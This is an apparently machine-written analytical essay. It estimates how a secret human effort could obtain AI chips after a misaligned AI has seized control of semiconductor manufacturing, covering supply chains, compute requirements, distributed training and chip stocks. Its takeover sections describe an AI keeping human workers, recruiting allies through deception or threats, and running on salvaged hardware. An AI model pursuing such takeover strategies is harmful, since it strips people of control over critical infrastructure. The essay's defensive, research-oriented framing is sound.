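# Acquiring AI accelerators when an adversary controls semiconductor fabrication

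## What would it mean for an AI to control chipmaking?

Artificial intelligence (AI) accelerators, or AI chips, are processors that specialise in the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. The best-known example is Nvidia's H100. Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of a single H100. Very few companies can produce AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. The United States already uses this concentration to keep advanced chips away from China, and an AI system that gained control of the same companies could keep advanced chips from everyone.

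This scenario begins after a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, has gained lasting control over key institutions and industries, including chipmaking. We call it the entrenched AI, or the adversary. The covert project is a secret human effort to build a second AI system that could dislodge it. The project needs AI accelerators, and the entrenched AI has good reason to withhold them.

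Several assumptions sit inside that description. People are still alive, and at least some of them can travel, trade and rent a building. The entrenched AI does not know about this particular project, though it expects that somebody will try. The project has competent engineers and enough money, so chips are what it lacks. (Whether the second system would turn out any better than the first is a separate problem, and a serious one.)

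No AI has ever controlled chipmaking. The nearest evidence comes from governments that have tried to deny chips to other governments, and from data on an industry that people still run. Some of this evidence applies better than the rest. Successful smuggling shows that human customs officers miss things, but a more capable enforcer might miss far fewer. A country's failure to rebuild chipmaking with open state support is more likely to carry over, because a small hidden group would face the same physics with fewer resources of every kind.

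### One chip, from design to data centre

Engineers first design a chip as a computer file, using electronic design automation software and ready-made blocks of circuitry, called core IP, that they buy from other firms. US firms had 96% of the market for the software and 52% of the market for core IP, and the UK-based firm Arm had another 43% of the core IP market, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses data from around 2021. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists Cadence and Synopsys among the dominant firms at this stage.

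Nvidia designs most AI accelerators. One rough measure of this is its share of world consumption of the specialised memory these chips need. That share rose from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% by the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's main rival is Google, which develops chips called TPUs with the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e.

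Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its finished designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry builds the chips in a factory, or fab, on thin discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, forecast a 44% share for TSMC in 2026, which is lower because it covers a wider market that includes companies making chips of their own design.

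Neither figure isolates the factories that matter most for AI. The industry sorts its manufacturing technology into generations, called process nodes, and labels them in nanometres (nm). The labels no longer measure any part of a chip, but smaller numbers still mean denser and more efficient transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. "Leading-edge" here means 5 nm and below, and "older" means 7 nm and above. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* attributes the vast majority of world capacity at 3 nm and 5 nm to TSMC. But TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm chips to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. An AI that seized only TSMC would therefore leave two leading-edge manufacturers outside its control.

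Inside the fab, the wafer gains its circuits one layer at a time. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes the cycle behind a single layer:

1. A machine deposits a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer.
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical.
3. A lithography machine projects light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and shrinks the image onto the photoresist.
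4. Baking and developing fix the pattern.
5. Reactive gases etch away the excess material and leave the circuit pattern behind.
6. A beam of ions may then tune the electrical properties of the silicon.
7. A last step removes the remaining photoresist, and the cycle begins again for the next layer.

Turning a wafer into a finished chip can take up to six months, so anyone who secretly added an order to a fab's production would have to hide it for about that long.

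The third step, lithography, limits how small the features can be. The limit follows a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus that light. k₁ depends on the optics and the process, and engineers try to lower it. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the standard model has an NA of 0.33. Dividing wavelength by NA gives about 143 nm for immersion DUV and 41 nm for EUV, so at equal k₁ an EUV machine prints features about three and a half times finer.

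A fab without EUV can still reach about 7 nm by exposing the same layer several times with different masks. Each extra exposure adds steps and chances for misalignment, which tends to lower the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). Manufacturers use EUV for the most advanced chips, and only ASML makes EUV machines. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems of all types in 2025, few enough for an attentive owner to know where each one is. Older machines are harder to track, because about 95% of the systems ASML has sold over the past 30 years are still in use, and many customers resell the ones they no longer need.

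A fab can't make chips with lithography machines alone, though they get most of the attention. Dataquest's *Who really controls chip supply?*, drawing on an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, says that Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron lead in etching and deposition tools, and that KLA leads in the inspection tools that find defects.

A finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit. Saws cut the wafer into separate pieces, or dies, in a step called dicing. One Japanese company, DISCO, held an estimated 60–70% of the market for dicing and grinding equipment in 2025, according to Morningstar's *Disco Corp*. DISCO is one of several firms that most of the chip industry depends on but few outsiders have heard of.

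The computing die is of little use without fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the computing die and feeds it data. Only three companies make it in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their rounded market shares in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. Memory has also become the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up about two-thirds of component costs by the end of 2025, and that Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of it.

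Packaging connects the computing die to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on a thin silicon layer that carries very dense wiring between them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC essentially controls the world's capacity for this step too, and Zeng reports a target of 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month.

Memory and packaging are better places to watch for AI chips than the fab. Epoch AI estimates that the four big US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used much of the rest. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, however, go almost entirely into AI products. A covert order for computing dies might therefore pass as an order for non-AI chips, while an order for HBM would have few innocent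 explanations.

From there the work is less specialized. Contract manufacturers, of which Taiwan's Foxconn is the largest, mount the packaged chips on circuit boards and build them into servers with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. The servers go mostly to a few large buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world stock at around 20 million H100e in spring 2026.

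The dominant firms in chipmaking depend on a very large supply chain. *Global semiconductor market shares* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2022) reports that chip production takes over 1,000 steps and about 300 materials, and that large producers rely on up to 16,000 suppliers. ASML alone has 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 staff. The report also identifies more than 50 points in the chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market. An adversary could deny chips to other people by holding just one of those points, but it would need all of them to keep working if it wanted to go on getting chips itself.

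### Three levels of control

"Control of chipmaking" can therefore mean quite different things, and the covert project's prospects depend heavily on which.

- Level 1: the AI controls the leading-edge fabs and EUV. It decides what TSMC, Samsung and Intel make at 5 nm and below, and who gets EUV machines, spare parts and repairs. Older fabs, second-hand tools and the resale market in chips stay in human hands.
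- Level 2: the AI controls all chipmaking and the distribution records. Its reach extends to older fabs, memory makers, packaging plants and toolmakers. It also holds the books, and can look up which chip went to which buyer.
- Level 3: the AI has everything in Level 2 and keeps the physical world under close surveillance. It watches freight, electricity use, buildings, payments and conversations closely enough to notice a hidden data centre or workshop that appears in no record.

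Level 1 resembles the position that the United States and its allies already hold towards China, so the evidence from China fits this level best, though imperfectly. Western export controls extend to less advanced technology than Level 1 does. ASML needs a licence to export immersion DUV machines from the EU, as well as the more advanced EUV ones. But China also has a growing chip industry of its own to fall back on. SMIC is the world's third-largest foundry, and the memory maker CXMT went from 4% to 10% of the world market for ordinary working memory (DRAM) in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also describes gains by Chinese makers of chip equipment between 2019 and 2024. A covert project might buy from such firms at Level 1, but it could not at Level 2, because the AI would own them too.

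No government has ever had Level 2. Outsiders today cannot say exactly how many accelerators exist. Epoch AI infers production from company accounts and component supplies, and runs 10,000 simulations to estimate the uncertainty. An AI with the companies' internal records would know the number. It would also know which chips had gone missing, provided that nobody had falsified the records and that buyers had to account for what they held. Level 3 has no precedent on a world scale, and any claim about it rests on reasoning about physical traces such as heat, noise and power use.

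### Could an AI hold this industry at all?

All of this assumes that an AI could take over chipmaking and keep it running. A post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, gives reasons to doubt this. It argues that an AI that killed everybody on Earth within the same second, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has pictured, would probably kill itself as well. AI systems need electricity, and people run the power plants and replace the parts that break. AI systems also need graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of accelerator that Nvidia sells, which the post says last about five to seven years. Replacements come from a supply chain with only a few key firms at each step, in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary skill is not written down, and engineers pass it on through apprenticeship.

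ASML is trying to keep a line of lithography machines from the early 1990s in service until at least 2035. It lists the "loss of domain knowledge as experienced engineers retire" among the obstacles, and its remedies include recovering documentation and reverse engineering. A newcomer would have more trouble understanding these machines than ASML, which built them.

AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work all this out for itself, but says that it could not be sure without trying, and that an AI with long-term goals should not stake its survival on skills it has never tested. Practising would risk exposure, because although people may find it hard to tell whether an AI is lying about its goals, they would find it much easier to notice that it was running a chip fab or maintaining a power grid. Robots with hands as good as human ones would help, but, as the post notes, most people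 have such hands and still take years to learn a trade. If the AI instead tried to coerce or persuade the people who have the skills, it would need the cooperation of all the relevant ones, across many countries, which would be harder, according to the post, than winning over a small, select group.

That last step looks like the weak one. Technicians in a Taiwanese fab will work for a salary and decent conditions without sharing their employer's goals or even knowing what they are. An AI that controlled the boards and bank accounts of a few dozen companies would have the cooperation those companies already get. A reader's comment under the AI Impacts post makes a similar but broader complaint, that the argument overstates the difficulties because it includes no attempt to solve the problem from the AI's side.

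*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, considers the problem from the AI's side. It supposes AI systems no cleverer than people. On its assumptions, the computing power that trained the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equal to perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money, operate robots remotely and break into computer systems. They could also use deception, threats, or sincere offers of better treatment once the AIs were in charge to recruit human allies, who could hold property and run sites for them. The essay is about winning a conflict and does not discuss running a fab, so it does not solve the apprenticeship problem. But it does show how an AI could keep the existing workforce in place while it learned.

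Even if the takeover went badly and the supply chain collapsed, an AI with a few robots, some solar panels and the contents of abandoned data centres could run on salvaged chips and rebuild slowly. It might also settle for a cruder chip industry than today's, which companies have optimised for cost. For instance, electron-beam machines can draw very fine patterns without EUV. They are far too slow to be commercial, but an AI willing to wait could run huge numbers of them. Sceptics reply that the robots, spare parts and power equipment all come from the same economy that has just collapsed. This objection is strongest against an AI that depends on the electricity grid and large data centres, and weaker against one that can run on a small, scattered stock of hardware.

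On balance, the dependence argument gives good reason to doubt a sudden extermination but little reason to doubt a quiet takeover that keeps everyone at work. A covert human project also assumes a takeover of this second kind, since it needs living people with some freedom of movement. So the most likely version of an entrenched AI, at least in its early years, is one that owns the fabs and still employs the people in them.

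If AI Impacts is right about how hard the skills are to copy, the AI would need its human workforce for years, perhaps many. Throughout that time, people in the fabs, warehouses and repair teams could help the covert project by miscounting a shipment, passing on a manual or teaching a recruit. If the AI broke the supply chain by mistake, neither side would get new chips, and both would have to rely on ageing stock. The project might even gain from that if its own chips lasted.

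If the AI keeps people working, as Karnofsky's argument suggests it could, nothing forces a crisis and the insiders keep their jobs. But waiting would shrink any secret stock of chips relative to new sales. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If an entrenched AI kept up that pace, a secret stock equal to 1% of one quarter's sales would equal only 0.16% of a quarter's sales two years later.

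Once robots can do the work of a fab's technicians and its thousands of suppliers, the AI would no longer need human workers, and the covert project would lose the insiders who were its best source of chips and knowledge. The project would then have to rely on hardware and skills that were already out of the AI's reach. Nobody knows how long this change would take, and the project would be unwise to assume that it has decades.

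The project can try to get chips in four ways in the time it has. It can divert new chips from the authorised supply chain to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. It can hoard existing chips and run them secretly. It can make its own chips on older processes, which don't need EUV. Or it can try to rebuild chipmaking, including the tools and materials.

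## How many chips would a covert project need?

Estimates range from about a thousand H100s to a few million. Most of that range comes from disagreement about what the second AI would need to do, which is harder to work out than the training arithmetic.

### The budget for one training run

Developers measure a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A language model takes roughly six of these for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a fragment of text) in its training data. The number of chips follows from this formula:

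training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful training, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for an H100 and a utilisation of 40%. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one H100 delivers:

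10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP a year

The largest training run with a published compute estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That much compute would take about 40,000 H100s running for one year, or about 145,000 running for 100 days.

Larger runs have very probably happened since. Epoch AI finds that the training compute (computing power) of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend holds, the largest run at the end of 2026 would need around 400,000 H100-years, though this figure is an extrapolation and doesn't describe any actual model. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model nicknamed Spud were the first models big enough to make full use of 10²⁷ FLOP, or about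 80,000 H100-years. That guess is based on likely model sizes, so Grok 4 remains the better reference point.

Grok 4 was not an efficient model, though. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month later, performed similarly with around a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. That would be about 8,000 H100-years.

Low utilisation raises the number of chips needed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15–35% utilisation for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, it assumes 5–20%, because the chips spend most of that stage generating attempts, which memory speed limits. The paper's figures are for Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100's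 arithmetic speed but has slower memory and connections. If half of Grok 4's FLOP went into reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the whole run would take 100,000 H100-years.

A project short of chips could also run them for longer. According to Epoch AI, commercial developers gain little from runs of more than about nine months, because a developer who started later would have better chips, more money and better methods. A covert project has a fixed stock of chips, so only its methods improve while it waits. If methods become r times more efficient each year, the best length for a run with a fixed deadline is 1/ln(r) years, or eleven months at r = 3 and five months at r = 10. If methods have stopped improving, the project should start at once.

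### How fast does the requirement fall?

The figure of 40,000 H100-years assumes the methods of 2025. Better algorithms and data let later developers reach the same capability with less computation, which researchers call algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is the source of the usual figure of about 3x a year. At that rate, three years of progress would cut the requirement 27-fold, from 40,000 H100-years to about 1,500.

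More recent estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and picked out those that reached each level of capability with the least computation so far. Depending on how it averaged the trends, it got 16x or 60x a year. Epoch AI's best guess is 10x. The consequences for the project differ enormously:

| Yearly progress | Where the rate comes from | Grok 4's 40,000 H100-years after three years |
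|---|---|---|
| 2x | Low end of the 80% intervals from Epoch AI and MIRI | 5,000 |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 1,500 |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess (interval 2–50x) | 40 |
| 20x | MIRI's expectation for the following year (interval 2–200x) | 5 |

A covert project would be unwise to plan on the last two rows. The data behind them are thin, since companies rarely publish their training compute and a trend line may rest on a handful of models. Taken literally, the comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4 implies progress of 5¹² (about 240 million) times a year. Epoch AI also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that one of its papers may have overestimated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine, because the paper assumed all labs had equally good methods at any given time.

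Epoch AI thinks that much of the recent progress comes from better data, including text written by larger models. DistilBERT, an early example of learning from a larger model, kept 97% of that model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train the larger model. A covert project could learn from old models it had saved. The strongest available teacher would be the entrenched AI, but asking it for millions of answers would be risky, and so would training a rival on text written by a misaligned AI.

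The computation saved by better algorithms also depends on the scale of training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the modern components of a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with older ones to measure how much computation each had saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they attribute 88% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes: the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and quantity of data.

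Grok 4 and its competitors already use both of those changes. A covert project would start with them and could not gain from them again, so 3x a year may be too high for the future. The evidence is inconclusive, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale they draw conclusions about, and did not test better data or later training stages. So 3x seems a fair planning figure, cautious compared with the newest estimates and perhaps a little generous compared with Gundlach and colleagues' findings.

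These rates apply to a world in which thousands of researchers share ideas and have more chips every year. An entrenched AI would have no reason to publish its methods. After the takeover, the project could count on methods that were already public and those it discovered itself.

### Experiments and agents

Research also takes chips, because small experiments can be misleading. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Other ideas work only at large scale. Reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, so a team that tested it only at that scale would have dropped it.

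Denain and Wu used company accounts to compare spending on final training runs with total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. All the computing together therefore cost between four and ten times as much as the runs that produced the released models. Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending rather than FLOP, and that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Spending is the more useful measure for a covert project, which has to obtain every chip whether or not the chip is kept busy.

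A follower should need fewer experiments than a leader because it can copy what works. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai does not, so the two companies provide little evidence either way. Dean forecasts that a leading company in 2027 will use about 20% of its compute for training runs, 35% for experiments and 20% for generating training data, so the total is again about five times the final run. A project that stuck to proven methods could probably achieve a lower ratio than any of these companies. It would have to use some of the compute it saved to check that its new system was trustworthy, since the project's purpose is to build a system that can be trusted.

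Once it had a model, the project would need to run many copies of it as agents. Dean expects a leading company at the end of 2027 to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its 15–20 million H100e, or roughly one H100e per copy. That assumes specialised chips and a lot of progress before then, so one copy might need several H100s today. However, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms for running models become about three times more efficient each year. A thousand fast agents would then need little compute compared with training, though the entrenched AI could run far more.

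### Starting from a downloaded model

The project may not need to train a model from scratch. Several companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of these about four months behind the best closed models. By October, the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the leading open model. On those figures, the best open models passed the level of Grok 4 some time ago. Anyone who saved a copy of one before the takeover would have that level of ability for the cost of some hard drives.

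A project would therefore have no reason to use 1,500 H100-years to reproduce a model it already had, unless it distrusted the downloaded models and wanted one whose whole history it knew. It might distrust them because a developer, or an AI working for one, could have trained hidden behaviour into a model before releasing it. For most projects, the more important question is how much further training would improve the best model on the drive.

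Copying skills from one model into another takes very little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China. Training a student model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which three H100s could finish in about a week. The student scored 62.1% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with 71.5% for its teacher. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%.

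But a student model trained this way mostly approaches its teacher's ability without exceeding it. To go further, the project would need large-scale reinforcement learning, with tasks to practise on and a reliable way to grade the results. Epoch AI estimates that the entire training of DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 320 H100-years at 40% utilisation, and guesses that OpenAI's comparable o1 took ten times as much. A thousand or so H100s could therefore do substantial further training on a downloaded model within a year.

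The four-month gap would widen, because it stays at four months only while companies keep releasing new open models, and an entrenched AI could stop them. The best model on the drive would then fall further behind every month.

### Can training run on scattered sites?

Dean estimates that AI data centres in 2023 needed about 1.3 kilowatts of power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 40,000 H100s would draw over 50 megawatts, which is hard to hide in one place. Many small sites would be easier to hide, but ordinary training is difficult to spread out because the chips exchange corrections to the model after every batch of data. Over a typical home connection, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

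DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, avoids most of the problem. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then exchange and average only the total change to each copy. Up to 500 steps can pass between exchanges with a small loss of quality. Sites can cut the traffic further by sending only the largest changes and rounding them off.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest finished model from training of this kind. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and an ordinary internet connection, and they could join or leave freely. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,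 the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. It did slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B on most of the other tests.

LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so it is a low bar by current standards. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. If the compute needed to match Grok 4 fell threefold each year for three years, it would still be about 40 times what Covenant-72B used.

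Besides the time spent on communication, splitting training across sites loses efficiency because copies that train separately drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of what each has learned. Training at eight sites instead of one takes about 1.5 times as much computation for the same result. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would take six times as much. That penalty is heavy, but a covert project might well choose ten or twenty sites rather than thousands.

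*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. In related tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for the conventional one. The system kept running when whole sites dropped out, and it could combine different generations of Google's chips in a single run. Both features would help a covert project with ageing, mismatched chips.

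The company Macrocosmos went further and split the model itself, so that each site needed only one chip. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes training a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, in five US data centres. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one building. Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At that pace, training on as much text as Covenant-72B used would have taken more than five years, so Orion-100B shows only that the method works at this size.

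None of these teams was trying to hide. Covenant's participants coordinated through a public blockchain and exchanged files through a commercial cloud service. Judging by the compression figures, each participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round, or around 135 gigabytes a day. Encryption would hide the contents of these uploads, but a Level 3 adversary could still search for the regular bursts of traffic. If participants exchanged files every 500 steps instead of every 30, as Covenant's did, the time between exchanges would grow from 20 minutes to more than five hours. That would be long enough for people to carry drives between sites in the same city, though nobody seems to have tried it.

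Most of the project's other work is easier to scatter. Epoch AI notes that generating training data and making practice attempts for reinforcement learning are easier to run in parallel than pre-training. Separate experiments can run without exchanging any data. Since the final run uses a minority of the project's total compute, the losses from scattering would fall on a fairly small part of it.

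### Is a fixed level of ability enough?

So far the target has been a model of some fixed ability. Whether that is the right target matters more than anything else in the calculation.

On the optimistic view, the second AI has one job, such as finding a way into the systems that the entrenched AI depends on, and once it can do that job, the adversary's size doesn't matter. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. If the job is like this, the project needs few chips, and fewer each year as methods improve.

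The difficulty of the job depends on the adversary. GLM-5.3's attacks relied on a delay between writing a fix and delivering it to users. Human organisations have such delays, but an AI that controlled the software could almost eliminate them. It could also use its own models to look for the same weaknesses first, so a level of ability that was enough in the first year might be useless by the fifth.

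The parity position holds that the project must keep roughly level with an adversary whose computing power is growing. The best evidence for it comes from commercial competition. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' answers. The leaders are at least as likely to invent better methods, and they can copy their rivals' methods too. Training on a leader's answers might cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

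A covert project would be in a worse position than those companies. It could not hire the adversary's researchers or read its papers, and its stock of chips would stay fixed while the adversary's grew every year.

However, companies compete for customers across every kind of task, and a covert project would not have to. It could attack one weak point, while an entrenched AI would have to defend all of them and use much of its compute to run factories, power grids and everything else it had taken over. These advantages would not help much if the adversary were vastly more intelligent as well as larger. The commercial evidence also covers only gaps of about ten times between otherwise similar companies.

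A fixed threshold seems plausible in the first year or two, while the entrenched AI still depends on human institutions and their slow software updates. After that, the number of chips needed probably rises with the adversary's strength, even if it never reaches parity. This favors moving quickly over waiting for better algorithms.

### Three requirements

Three figures cover most of this range. Each is a number of H100e running for one year.

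| Requirement | H100e | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,500 | Further training of a downloaded model, then running hundreds of agents or more |
| Middle | 40,000 | A complete development programme, with experiments, for a new model |
| High | 2 million | About a tenth of the adversary's compute, if it held the whole world stock of spring 2026 |

The low figure of 1,500 H100s fits the most optimistic version of the threshold position. At the 10% utilisation typical of reinforcement learning, these chips would deliver about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1's entire training used. The same number of chips would also be enough to train one Grok 4 equivalent after three years of progress at 3x a year, but would leave no compute for experiments.

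The middle figure includes computation that the low one leaves out. If half of that 1,500 H100-year run is reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run needs about 3,750 H100-years. If the final run is a tenth of the total, as at OpenAI, the whole programme needs nearly 40,000. With MiniMax's proportions, it would need about 17,000. Spreading the final run over eight sites would add only about 2,000. A project that trusted its downloaded model could instead give it about as much extra training as Grok 4 received in total, and hope to end up with a model well beyond Grok 4. The middle figure is the most useful of the three for planning because it allows for mistakes and for some improvement by the adversary.

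The high figure, 2 million H100e, is for a project that has to compete. It is about the size of OpenAI's computing supply at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at 10–15% of the world's operational total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If the adversary's compute grew at that rate, the high figure would rise to about 5 million after one year and 13.5 million after two. The low and middle figures could be halved if the project took two years, as long as the chips kept working and the adversary had not moved too far ahead to catch.

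## How many AI chips already exist, and who holds them?

Chip companies had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 33 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by mid-2026. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to 12.6 million H100e by mid-2025, and multiplying that by the 2.6-fold yearly growth in world capacity that it later found gives the 2026 total.

Older totals are lower mainly because they cover sales up to an earlier date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the total at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's May figure of 20 million counts chips sold through the end of 2025. Most of the difference is one more quarter of sales, about 4.5 million H100e according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. If growth continues at the same rate, the total will pass 50 million by the end of 2026.

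### Counting chips from company accounts

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing each quarter's revenue from computing products among chip types, using hints from earnings calls, and then dividing by each type's average price. It estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips at $43,000 each in the third quarter of 2025. A B300 can do about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so those chips count as 1.37 million H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

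In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs from Broadcom's accounts, because Google has mostly kept the chips for itself. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon. Large data centres set a minimum for Amazon's total, but the central estimate depends on indirect evidence. Most of the intervals for particular chips extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. Errors for different chips should partly cancel in the world total, though a wrong assumption about Nvidia's prices would affect most of that total.

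The number of chips sold also differs from the number working. New chips take weeks or months to install, so only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, depending on the delay. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but this matters little while the stock is growing this fast. It also leaves out unsold inventory, which it puts at $21 billion for Nvidia at the end of 2025. Meeting the middle requirement of 40,000 H100e would take about 16,000 B300s, worth roughly $700 million, so that inventory would have been enough even if only a tenth of it was finished chips.

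### The large owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the stock among its owners. Combined with figures for individual companies, it gives roughly this picture for the end of 2025:

| Owner | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.2 million | 46% |
| Chinese companies, from official sales | 1.2 million | 6% |
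| CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.2 million | 16% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others, so any errors in them affect it too. But it agrees with a separate estimate by Epoch AI that about a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity belongs to owners Epoch can't list.

An adversary that controlled the five big US companies would hold 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. Their share is rising, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so if the adversary took over the cloud companies, many of the people who know best how to train a large model would immediately lose access to their hardware. Recruiting those people for a covert project might be easier than finding chips for them.

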